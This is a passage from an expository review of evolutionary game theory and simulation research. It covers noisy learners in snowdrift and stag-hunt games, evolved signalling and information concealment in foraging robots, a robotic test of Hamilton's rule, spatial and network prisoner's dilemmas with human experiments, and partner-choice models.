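3. If the sensitive learner gives in, the noisy learner earns 1.5. The sensitive learner is now the one cooperating, but it risks mutual defection only 17% of the time, because it responds even to a loss of 0.1.

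The noisy learner thus benefits from being accidentally stubborn. The Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* compares this to a shared office kitchen, where people who care less about cleanliness clean less often and leave the work to those who care more.

Imprecision helps only up to a point, since two noisy learners waste many rounds on mutual defection. Against a noisy partner, a sensitive learner does slightly better than a noisy one, as the left column of the table shows. In the simulations, $\beta$ rose from 0 and settled near 5.6, where neither noisier nor more sensitive mutants could invade. Couto and colleagues find a finite value of $\beta$ throughout a large class of snowdrift games. By their condition, this class includes every hawk-dove game in which the prize is worth more than half the cost of a fight, such as the example with *V* =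 7 and *C* = 10.

In stag-hunt games, the population can split into two groups. Both players in these games do best if both cooperate (hunt a stag together), but a player who cooperates alone does worst, so defection (catching a hare) is safer. When defection is the better choice against a partner who tosses a coin, two sensitive learners tend to get stuck in mutual defection. A noisy learner sometimes cooperates by chance, and a sensitive partner then cooperates too. In one example, $\beta$ rose to about 3 before the population split into a group that moved almost at random and a group that nearly always chose the best reply. Average payoffs eventually rose after the split. No split occurred in games where cooperation was the better choice against a coin-tossing partner.

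The model does not penalise careful learning, so the advantage of noise comes entirely from its effect on the partner. All three outcomes also occurred in three-player games, although this effect could be weaker in larger groups. Couto and colleagues then tried four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning. For each rule they found games in which sensitivity settled at a finite value, though the games often differed from rule to rule.

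The speed of evolution may matter more. In earlier simulations by György Szabó, Jeromos Vukov and Attila Szolnoki, players on a grid could change their noise level as quickly as their strategy, and the population did not branch. Couto and colleagues point out that those players had no lasting differences in sensitivity, so a noisy learner had no time to benefit from a more sensitive partner.

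## Robots that evolve honest or misleading signals

In the games described so far, the modeller set the payoffs and, in the cheap-talk game, also what a signal meant. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved robots that search for food and can switch on a blue light. Whether the light meant anything, and whether showing it was an advantage, depended on how the other robots had evolved.

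### Ten robots, food and poison

Ten robots start at random positions in a square arena 3 m wide, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both sources emit red light visible everywhere in the arena. A robot can tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each source, which is grey for food and black for poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gains a point if it is on the food disc and loses one if it is on the poison disc. A trial lasts one minute, and each group has ten trials.

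Each robot has two tracks, floor sensors, a camera that sees in all directions and a ring that can glow blue. Its controller is a small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs. Two inputs register food and poison, and the other eight measure the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Two outputs drive the tracks, and the third switches on the blue light whenever its value is above zero. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The 30 weights are the robot's genes and stay the same for life, so the robots evolve but do not learn. Their only memory comes from the food and poison inputs, which halve about every 0.7 seconds after a robot leaves a disc.

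Robots neither gain nor lose points directly by producing light. But only eight of the ten robots fit around the food, and they sometimes push each other away. A robot that lights up while feeding may therefore attract competitors and lose its place.

### Clones or strangers, individuals or groups

Floreano and colleagues varied two conditions, relatedness and the level of selection. Relatedness is the genetic similarity of group members compared with the population as a whole. Each group consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Under individual selection, the 200 highest-scoring robots out of 1,000 became parents of the next generation. Under group selection, all members of the 20 best groups out of 100 became parents. Both are forms of truncation selection, described in the previous section.

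For each of the four combinations, Floreano and colleagues evolved 20 separate populations of 100 groups for 500 generations, starting from random genes. They also evolved control populations of robots with their blue lights disabled. The table shows how the controls ranked and how performance changed when robots could use their lights.

| Group members | Selection acts on | Performance without blue light | Effect of blue light on performance |
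|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Groups | Highest | Increase |
| Clones | Individuals | Intermediate | Increase |
| Unrelated robots | Groups | Lowest | Increase |
| Unrelated robots | Individuals | Intermediate | 4.7% decrease |

Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, puts the three increases at between 7.1% and 16.7%. The controls were necessary because comparing only the final scores would have mixed up the effect of signalling with other differences in foraging. Even without lights, unrelated robots under group selection were the worst foragers, probably because a successful group also passes on the genes of its weak members.

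### Why helpful signals evolved

In a group of clones, any robot that follows a light to the food has the same genes as the robot that emitted the light, so the signaller's genes are passed on just as well if a clone takes its place at the food. Under group selection, robots reproduce only if their group is among the best, so even among unrelated robots, a signal that lowers the signaller's own score can help it pass on its genes.

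Two opposite signals evolved among clones under group selection. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored about a third higher on average, with 260 points against 197. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this is because a robot can keep signalling while it eats, and its blue light remains visible when feeding robots block the red light of the food.

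Yet no population in this treatment switched signals in the last 200 generations. If robots approach blue light because it marks food, a mutant that lights up at the poison sends its clones there, and a mutant that avoids blue light misses the food. Each change is harmful without the other, just as early defection in Axelrod's experiment was harmful until the genes for an apology were present. The poison signal was less firmly established in the other two treatments where signalling helped. Robots on the poison lit up only 18% of the time in one and 24% in the other, compared with 82% among clones under group selection, and four populations switched to signalling food.

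### Unrelated robots that hide the food

When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to light up away from the food in all 20 populations. Floreano and colleagues called this a deceptive strategy that draws competitors away from the food. Puzzlingly, robots in 17 of the 20 populations still approached blue light, even though it misled them.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied how the signal began. They first made robots switch their lights on and off at random, so that no signalling strategy could evolve. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, which increased the amount of blue light near the food. Approaching blue light therefore became useful even though no robot was signalling, and the robots were significantly attracted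 to it after generation 9. This also explains how a response can evolve before there is a signal to respond to, a problem that *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020) calls the main challenge in evolving communication.

Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light revealed. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view by the amount of blue light and noted which one contained the food. If $p_q$ is the share of the time that the food is in the quarter with rank $q$, the index of information is

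$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

The index is 0 if the food is equally often in each quarter, and 1 if its rank is always the same. For example, the index would be 0.12 if the food was in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

When light emission could evolve, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell sharply until generation 46. Robots that lit up while feeding attracted competitors and left fewer offspring. From generation 52 on, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. But the index never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end.

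Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback between signal and response. As the light becomes less informative, robots benefit less from approaching it. Lighting up near the food then attracts fewer competitors, so selection against it weakens, and mutations keep restoring some of the behaviour. At the end of the experiment, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light.

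The evidence for this feedback is suggestive but not strong. Selection against light near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation and recombination rates by a factor of 100 after generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, as expected if mutation maintains the behaviour. The information conveyed by the light did not fall, however, because the robots also became better foragers and gathered more densely around the food.

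### Deception without intention

"Deception" normally implies that someone intends another to believe something false. A controller with 30 weights has no representation of what another robot sees or believes, and it does not predict the effects of its light. *After 150 years of watching* (2022), a paper on comparing behaviour across species, calls the robots' strategy "functionally deceptive". In this sense, deception describes what a signal does to those who respond to it and why selection favoured it. The paper also argues that comparisons should concern how complex or flexible deception is, since simple systems can show it too.

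A functional definition still needs a criterion for when a signal misleads. Blue light marked food in some populations and poison in others, so one cannot call a particular flash false by itself. Mitri's thesis defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver ends up worse off than if it had not perceived the signal. It concludes that the unrelated robots concealed information rather than deceived each other. The light still weakly indicated where the food was, and the robots with the highest average score were slightly attracted to it, though robots that ignored it did about equally well.

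The 4.7% loss in performance is harder to reconcile with this reading, because robots that could safely ignore the light should not have been worse off for having it. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses, such as strong repulsion. These robots averaged 0.01 on a scale where the best response averaged 0.29. But even if all the others had scored 0.29, this group would have lowered the population's average by only about 2%. The rest of the loss could come from milder responses that were slightly worse than the best one, or from light that misled some robots. "Concealment" therefore describes the typical robot better, though the results do not exclude some deception.

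Mitri also tested whether honesty increases gradually with relatedness. Groups of eight robots had relatedness of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1, always under individual selection. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably the light indicated the direction of the food, and the better they performed. When Mitri made robots blind to blue light, performance no longer rose significantly with relatedness, so the improvement came from signalling. The overall amount of light hardly differed between the five levels, so counting signals alone would not have revealed the change from concealment to honest signalling.

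### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that a costly helping behaviour spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is their relatedness. This rule can explain why clones help each other find food and strangers don't, but the signalling experiments could not test it precisely. The cost of attracting competitors depended on how crowded the food was, and nobody had set its value.

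Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, designed a task with known costs and benefits. Eight small robots push food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determines whether the robot keeps the reward for a delivered item, worth $c$, or shares it. If it shares, it gets nothing and the other seven robots divide a reward of $b$ equally.

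To create a relatedness of 0.25, Waibel and colleagues formed groups of eight robots from three sets of clones with three, three and two members. Six of the robots have two clones among the other seven, and two have one, for an average of 1.75. Suppose a robot can either keep an item for 1 point or share it, which splits 4 points equally among the other seven. When it shares, an average of 1.75 × 4/7 = 1 point goes to its clones. This equals the point it gives up, so selection should favour neither keeping nor sharing. If the sets have six, one and one members, the average is 3.75 clones and relatedness is 0.54. The sharer's clones then get an average of 2.1 points for the 1 point given up, so sharing should spread. If all eight robots are unrelated, sharing should disappear however many points it gives the others.

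Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness ($r$) with five ratios of cost to benefit ($c/b$). For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations, copying robots in proportion to fitness. Sharing became common whenever $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their items on average, as they had at the start, but populations differed widely, as random drift would produce.

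Waibel and colleagues set the costs and benefits themselves, but this did not guarantee that the result would match Hamilton's rule. The rule predicted the outcome even though its usual derivations assume that genes have small effects and act independently, and the robots' genes met neither assumption. In tests on evolved robots, more than 40% of mutations changed foraging performance by over a quarter, and the effect of a mutation depended on another gene in about 59% of cases. The experiment did keep one important assumption, that benefits add up. A shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared, whereas in nature the value of help often depends on what others do.

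Measuring these quantities in animals is difficult. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that there have been relatively few tests of the rule, and hardly any in vertebrates that help raise others' young. They found that helping lowered the survival of long-tailed tits, but needed data from a long-term field study to show it.

### What happened on physical robots

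In all three studies, the robots evolved entirely in simulation. A single population in the 2007 experiment needed 500,000 one-minute trials, which would have taken nearly a year of continuous use of a real arena. The simulator modelled the robots' physical properties, and when Floreano and colleagues loaded evolved genes into real robots at the end of the experiment, the robots behaved like the simulated ones. Waibel and colleagues relied on an earlier demonstration that controllers evolved this way also work on physical robots.

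Transferring evolved controllers to physical robots is a useful check because, as Floreano and Keller (2010) explain in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, controllers may exploit peculiarities of a simulation and then fail in the real world. A successful transfer does not show that physical robots would have evolved the same signals over 500 generations. Mitri argues for simulating real robots on the grounds that this brought their bodies and cameras into the model, even though no one expected these to affect signalling. The information that the robots came to conceal arose from their bodies gathering around food, which a simple table of payoffs would have left out.

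Later simulations studied other kinds of helping and communication. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots foraged in pairs, without any memory of past encounters. In ten runs of each condition, helping became common in pairs of clones and stayed rare in unrelated pairs. Unrelated robots helped even less than they did when their partner was invisible, so they were actively avoiding helping. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023) is about signals for food that the receiver cannot see, as in the honeybee's waggle dance. Relatedness can also matter when robots copy controllers from each other during their lives. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) describes earlier work in which robots reduced their own chances of survival to help the robots they shared information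 with.

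## Cooperation among neighbours, in simulations and in experiments with people

Helping evolved among the robots when its benefits went to relatives. Cooperators on a grid can gain in a similar way without belonging to family groups. If agents copy only their neighbours, a copied strategy always appears next to the original, so cooperators tend to cluster together. Simulations show that this clustering can sustain cooperation under some conditions, but most experiments with people on grids and networks have not found the effect.

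### Nowak and May's grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May published a model whose agents have no memory and either always cooperate or always defect. Such cooperators would die out in a well-mixed population. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter, rebuild the model. One agent occupies each cell of a square grid, and every generation has three steps:

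1. Each agent plays once with each of its eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and once with itself. It adds up the payoffs.
2. Each agent compares its own total with those of its neighbours and picks the strategy of whoever scored highest.
3. All agents switch to the strategies they picked at the same moment.

Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns the temptation *b* against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. This is often called a weak prisoner's dilemma, because a player facing a defector gets 0 whatever it does. When *b* = 1.85 and 90% of players start as cooperators, clusters of both types expand, collide and break up indefinitely. The share of cooperators fluctuates around 31.8% for most starting patterns.

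To see why cooperators survive, suppose they fill the left half of the grid and defectors the right half, with a straight border between them. The totals depend only on how many cooperators each agent plays, counting itself:

| Agent | Cooperators it plays | Total payoff | Total at *b* = 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator away from the border | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator at the border | 6 | 6 | 6 |
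| Defector at the border | 3 | 3*b* | 5.55 |
| Defector away from the border | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defector at the border has cooperating neighbours with 6 points, and no defector nearby has more than 5.55, so it becomes a cooperator. A cooperator at the border has another cooperator behind it with 9 points, so it keeps cooperating. The border therefore moves one column into the defectors' territory each generation, as long as 3*b* is less than 6, which means *b* is less than 2.

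Defectors do better at corners. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5*b*, which is 9.25 points when *b* is 1.85. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so all the cooperators next to that corner switch to defection. The same happens at any *b* above 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2, cooperators advance along straight edges and defectors advance from corners, so the patterns never settle.

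In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) made the same kind of comparison for agents that play against their four neighbours but not against themselves. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator at a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and averages 2.25 points per game. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and averages 2. Cooperators can therefore advance in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma too, but they need a large enough cluster. In a 2 × 2 block, each cooperator has only two cooperating neighbours and averages 1.5, so the block disappears in the next generation. A 3 × 3 block survives and gains cells, because the cooperators in the middle of its sides average 2.25.

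Schweitzer and colleagues ran a simulation with a milder temptation of 3.5 and a punishment payoff of 0.5, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors scattered at random. Cooperators first dwindled to a few isolated clusters, then spread until they were the majority. Other payoffs led to different outcomes, including a minority of cooperators in small clusters and a complete takeover by defectors.

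### When agents update one at a time

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected to the third step of Nowak and May's model because few social systems have a clock that makes everyone change at once. They reran the model on a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the middle. When all agents updated together, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. When at most one agent updated at a time, every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations.

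The straight border shows how timing can matter this much. If a single defector at the border becomes a cooperator while the others wait, the defectors directly above and below it touch four cooperators each and earn 7.4 points. No cooperator that the new cooperator can see has more than 7, so unless something else changes first, it goes back to defection at its next update. When all the border defectors switch together, none of them remains to earn this higher score. One-at-a-time updating therefore stalls the cooperators' advance, while a defector that touches five cooperators can still turn them into defectors.

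In *Robustness and fragility*, Izquierdo and colleagues cite a result by Mukherji and colleagues that cooperation disappears at *b* = 1.85 even if only about 15% of the population fails to synchronise. But Huberman and Glance found that cooperation recovered when agents updated one at a time but reacted to old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation there was in the end.

Nowak and May replied, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994). They argued that cooperators and defectors can persist together under a much wider range of assumptions, including updates one at a time. Both sides are partly right, because the effect of update timing depends on the temptation to defect. Izquierdo and colleagues started from *b* = 1.85 and changed one assumption at a time. The border payoffs in this table follow from the rules of the model.

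| Change to the model at *b* = 1.85 | Border cooperator | Border defector | Cooperation in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5.55 | About 32% |
| Agents don't play themselves | 5 | 5.55 | None, or a few small clusters |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 instead of 0 | 6 | 6.15 | None, or a few small clusters |
| Agents update one at a time | 6 | 5.55 | None |
| 4% of choices are random | 6 | 5.55 | About 15% |
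| 5% of choices are random | 6 | 5.55 | About 3% |

Without self-play, or with a small payoff for mutual defection, the defector at the border earns more than the cooperator and the border stops moving. A few clusters can survive because the cooperators inside them still have the highest scores, but a little noise destroys these clusters. Self-play makes sense if each cell represents a small population of agents with the same strategy, but it is harder to justify if each cell represents one individual.

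At *b* = 1.3, cooperation survived all these changes together, with 5% of choices made at random. The share of cooperators rose from 25% to more than half. At this value of *b*, a cooperator at the border earns 5 points and a defector only 4.4, so cooperators can keep their advantage despite some disorder. Huberman and Glance were therefore right that the famous patterns depend on all players updating at the same time, but spatial cooperation in general does not. It does depend on which strategies are available. In the 2026 study by Song and colleagues, suspicious cooperators let cooperation survive stronger dilemmas on a grid.

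### Why neighbours can hurt cooperation in the snowdrift game

The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather stay in the car while the other shovels, but would shovel alone if that were the only way to get home. Like the hawk-dove game, it leads to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004), a companion to a *Nature* paper Hauert wrote with Michael Doebeli, shows that moving the game to a grid tends to reduce cooperation.

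Hauert rescales both games so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 + *r* in either game. The cooperator gets −*r* in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 − *r* in the snowdrift game, where *r* rises with the cost of cooperating. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game settles at 1 − *r*. The earlier hawk-dove example, with a prize of 7 and an injury cost of 10, corresponds to *r* = 0.7, which gives 30% doves.

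Rare cooperators do well in a large, well-mixed population because most defectors never meet one. At *r* = 0.7, each cooperator earns about 0.3 per game, while defectors, who mostly meet each other, earn almost nothing. On a grid, an agent competes with the same neighbours it plays against. A lone cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, but each of those neighbours earns 1.7 from exploiting it, so selection works against the cooperator.

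Cooperators form clusters in both games, but the clusters have different shapes. EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials, describes compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators survive by limiting their contact with defectors. In the snowdrift game, the clusters grow thin branches into the defectors' territory, because mixing with the other type is advantageous. These branches put many defectors next to cooperators they can exploit, and at high *r* the cooperators die out.

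In these simulations, a neighbour takes over a cell with a probability proportional to its lead in payoff, which is a gentler copying rule than Nowak and May's. The contrast between the two games held whether cells updated together or one at a time, and on square, triangular and hexagonal grids. It did not always hold when agents inherited a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed move. In that case, the grid increased cooperation in the snowdrift game under one-at-a-time updates and reduced it under simultaneous ones. Switching to one-at-a-time updates therefore supported cooperation here, although the same switch had ruined it in Huberman and Glance's simulations.

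### Networks with a few highly connected agents

On a grid, all agents away from the edge have the same number of neighbours, but in many real networks a few hubs have far more contacts than everybody else. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco showed in a series of papers from 2005 that such networks can greatly promote cooperation. In *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, Izquierdo and colleagues reproduce the result with 10,000 agents on a network where new agents prefer to link to well-connected ones. Agents have about four neighbours on average. An agent's payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.1875 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.1875 for cooperating with a defector.

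Each agent plays all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. It then picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability that rises with the difference. When half the agents started as cooperators, almost all were cooperating after a few thousand generations. On networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours, defection prevailed.

For example, a hub with 100 neighbours, half of them cooperators, scores 50 × 1 − 50 × 0.1875 = 40.6 points if it cooperates. An agent with two neighbours can score at most 2.4, so the hub's neighbours tend to copy it, and as they do, its score rises towards 100. A defecting hub scores more at first, 59.4 points, but its neighbours copy its defection and its score falls towards zero. Cooperating hubs thus end up with the highest scores and convert the rest of the network to cooperation.

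The mechanism needs hubs to be rich because they play more games. If agents average their payoffs, the cooperating hub's score is only 0.41 per game. A defector linked to that hub and to one other defector averages 0.59, so it has no reason to copy the hub. Izquierdo and colleagues found that averaging, among other changes, removed most of the cooperation:

| Change to the model | Outcome |
|---|---|
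| None | Nearly 100% cooperation |
| Average payoffs instead of totals | Very little cooperation |
| One random neighbour per generation | Everyone defects after a few generations |
| 1% of choices are random | About 50% cooperation |
| Temptation 1.375, sucker's payoff −0.375 | Everyone defects within a few hundred generations |
| 10% cooperators at the start | No cooperation in most runs |

With total payoffs, even subtracting the same amount from every outcome changes the result. Subtracting 0.25 per game takes 25 points from the hub and half a point from an agent with two neighbours, and it lowered cooperation significantly. It would have no effect in a model with averaged payoffs. Adding up payoffs is reasonable where each contact brings extra income at no extra cost. Where contacts take time or money to maintain, hubs probably have a smaller advantage than in the original model.

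### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, found a condition that covers many networks at once. Agents play the donation game with each neighbour. From here on, *b* is the benefit of cooperation, not the temptation, and *c* is its cost. If agents have *k* neighbours on average, selection favours cooperation when

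$$\frac{b}{c} > k$$

Helping every neighbour costs a cooperator *kc* in total, so the condition is met only when the benefit from a single cooperating neighbour is greater than *kc*.

A ring, where everyone has two neighbours, is simple enough to work out. Suppose a row of cooperators borders a row of defectors. At each step, a random agent dies, and its two neighbours compete to fill the place, with a slightly better chance for the one with the higher payoff. Only deaths at the border can change the number of cooperators:

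- If the last cooperator in the row dies, the competitors are a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours, who earned 2*b* − 2*c*, and a defector who earned *b* from the dead cooperator. The cooperator's lead is *b* − 2*c*.
- If the first defector dies, the competitors are a cooperator who earned *b* − 2*c* and a defector who earned 0. The cooperator's lead is again *b* − 2*c*.

Cooperators therefore tend to gain ground when *b* is greater than 2*c*, which is the general condition with *k* = 2.

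The condition assumes weak selection, very rare mutation, a population much larger than *k*, and neighbours who compete for a vacant place. It also depends on the order of events. If high earners reproduce first and their offspring then displace a random neighbour, a cooperator at the border on the ring, with *b* − 2*c*, competes directly with a defector with *b* and loses however large the benefit is. If nobody dies and agents instead either imitate a neighbour or keep their own strategy, with probabilities proportional to payoff, the ratio has to exceed *k* + 2. The threshold is also higher in small populations. On a grid of 16 agents that wraps around at the edges, with four neighbours each, the original rule requires a ratio above 7 instead of 4.

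### People on grids and networks

All of these models assume that successful strategies spread to neighbours. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) tested how people change strategy. Students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds in groups of 16 on a virtual 4 × 4 grid, choosing one move for all four neighbours. In some groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in others they changed at random. Cooperation declined in both kinds of group.

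The grid produced many different local situations, so Traulsen and colleagues could separate imitation from experimentation. If a player and all four neighbours have just made the same move and the player then switches, the player cannot be copying anyone. Players made such spontaneous changes more often than many models assume. This difference between people and simulated agents could greatly affect cooperation, because in Nowak and May's model at a temptation of 1.85, random choices 5% of the time were enough to remove nearly all of it.

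A grid of 16 players might be too small for clusters to form. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social experiments in the mesoscale*, therefore put 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 grid with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid each player 7 cents, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other outcomes paid nothing. The share of players who cooperated started at more than half and fell to roughly a fifth. It also fell in a control treatment that moved players to new positions every round.

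Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) also tested hubs in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Of their 1,229 participants, 625 played on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0. Cooperation fell from around 60% to roughly a third both on the grid and on the network with hubs, about the level seen in smaller groups and in populations without any structure.

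Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) got a different result in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. In a laboratory experiment, 109 students played for 50 rounds. With a benefit six times the cost, cooperation stayed high among players who kept the same two neighbours on a ring, but declined among players whose neighbours changed every round. An online experiment with 1,163 people varied both the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours between 2 and 6. Cooperation was high and stable when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and decayed when it did not. It also decayed when players were shuffled, even when the ratio was high.

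### Why the experiments differ

Participants in the experiments where cooperation declined did not behave like the agents in the models. Grujić and colleagues found that some players nearly always defected and fewer nearly always cooperated. A large group were more likely to cooperate when many neighbours had just cooperated, but mainly if they had just cooperated themselves. After defecting, these players tended to defect again, even when their neighbours had cooperated. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

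Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) then compared the data from all three experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* and found that moody conditional cooperation fitted each of them. They found no significant evidence that players imitated their best-scoring neighbour, or that they compared payoffs with one neighbour as in the imitation rule from the first section. Players' choices were affected by their neighbours' past actions, but not detectably by their neighbours' earnings.

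Network structure helped cooperation in the simulations because agents copied neighbours who earned more. On Nowak and May's grid, a defector at the border becomes a cooperator because a neighbouring cooperator has a higher score. On a network with hubs, agents copy a cooperating hub because it earns a lot. If people ignore earnings, neither process can start. Moody players who have defected once also respond less to cooperative neighbours, so they lose cooperation more easily than they regain it. This could explain why cooperation declines in every kind of network.

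Payoffs are another possible reason, and Rand and colleagues argue that earlier experiments failed because cooperation was not rewarding enough for the number of neighbours. This is difficult to check for the experiments with payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, because they have no fixed cost of cooperating. Defecting gains 3 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. There is a more general condition for such games, however, which belongs to the set of laws for weak selection that Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) review in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*. In a large population where neighbours compete for vacant places and everyone has *k* neighbours, selection favours cooperation over defection if

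$$(k+1)R + (k-1)S > (k-1)T + (k+1)P$$

With payoffs of *b* − *c*, −*c*, *b* and 0, this reduces to *b*/*c* > *k*.

On the 2010 grid with eight neighbours, the left side of the condition is 9 × 7 = 63 and the right side is 7 × 10 = 70, so the theory would not predict cooperation. On the 2012 grid with four neighbours, the left side is 5 × 7 = 35 and the right side is 3 × 10 = 30, so the condition is met, but cooperation still fell. By this measure, low rewards can explain the first failure but not the second. The condition assumes weak selection and that players copy based on payoff, and the 2012 participants did not seem to copy that way.

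The benefit-to-cost ratio's success in predicting cooperation in Rand and colleagues' experiment does not prove that participants copied high earners. On a ring, a row of cooperators touches defectors only at its two ends, so most members of a long row see only cooperation. People who respond to their neighbours' moves and ignore earnings could keep such a row going. Players at the ends would also have a reason to keep cooperating, because when the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a player with just one cooperating neighbour still earns more than in mutual defection. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the ratio and the number of neighbours constant and varying whether players can see each other's earnings.

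## Learning agents that choose partners or face mixed opponents

Agents on a grid have to play their neighbours, even those that treat them badly. If agents can leave a partner and look for another, cooperators may find each other without any fixed structure. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues gave agents this freedom in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994). In their model, strategies still evolve by breeding, but each agent also learns during its life which partners are worth playing.

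### Choosing and refusing partners

Each of 30 agents keeps an expected payoff for each of the other 29. All expectations start at 3, the reward for mutual cooperation. In each of 150 rounds, an agent offers a game to the agent from which it expects the most, as long as that is at least 1.6, the tolerance threshold. It accepts all offers from agents that meet the threshold and refuses the others. After an interaction, the expectation changes to

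$$\text{new} = 0.7 \times \text{old} + 0.3 \times \text{payoff just received}$$

Games have the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent gets 1 point when another refuses its offer, and 1.6 points if it neither makes nor accepts any offers. Ashlock and colleagues call such isolated agents wallflowers. An agent's fitness is the average of all the payoffs it receives.

With these settings, an agent keeps playing with a partner that has exploited it once, but not twice. Its expectation falls from 3 to 2.1 the first time it cooperates and its partner defects, and to 1.47 the second time. Two agents that always defect stop playing each other after four games.

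When Ashlock and colleagues let agents choose and refuse partners, populations settled into one of two patterns in nearly all of the 40 runs. Either everyone cooperated, or agents defected once against each new partner and then cooperated, which gave an average payoff of about 2.69. When partners were assigned at random and could not be refused, many populations never reached full cooperation, and average payoffs varied much more.

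The pattern with one initial defection often broke down for a while. A mutant that always cooperated gave every partner 5 points in their first game, so the others kept returning to it. It then collected so many payoffs of 3 that it had the highest score and left many offspring. Once there were enough of these cooperators to exploit, the agents that defected first outscored them, and the cooperators disappeared again.

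Less tolerant agents could end up isolated. Ashlock and colleagues reduced the weight on the old expectation from 0.7 to 0.4, so a single exploitation lowered the expectation to 1.2 and ended the relationship. Some populations then consisted of agents that defected against each other twice and became wallflowers. A mutant cooperator couldn't rescue such a population, because it got 0 from the defectors before it stopped playing them and so earned even less than they did.

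Raising the payoff for a refused offer had a similar effect. At 2.75 points, some populations became isolated, and when the payoff was high enough, almost all did. A defector that has exploited a cooperator still expects a high payoff from it and keeps making offers. If each refusal pays only 1 point, that expectation soon drops below the threshold and the offers stop. At 2.75 points it never does, so the defector keeps making offers and earns more from being refused than the cooperator earns as a wallflower.

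Isolation also depended on the starting population. On average, only about 1.5 of the 30 initial agents would have cooperated throughout with a copy of themselves, and a lone cooperator has no suitable partner. Isolation no longer occurred when Ashlock and colleagues doubled the population and lengthened the tournament at two settings that had produced it.

When the tolerance threshold could also evolve, selection raised it to an average of about 2.1, the level above which a single exploitation ends a relationship. The average payoff was about 2.8, lower than when the threshold was fixed at 1.6, partly because some of the intolerant populations became isolated.

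### Four rules for keeping a partner

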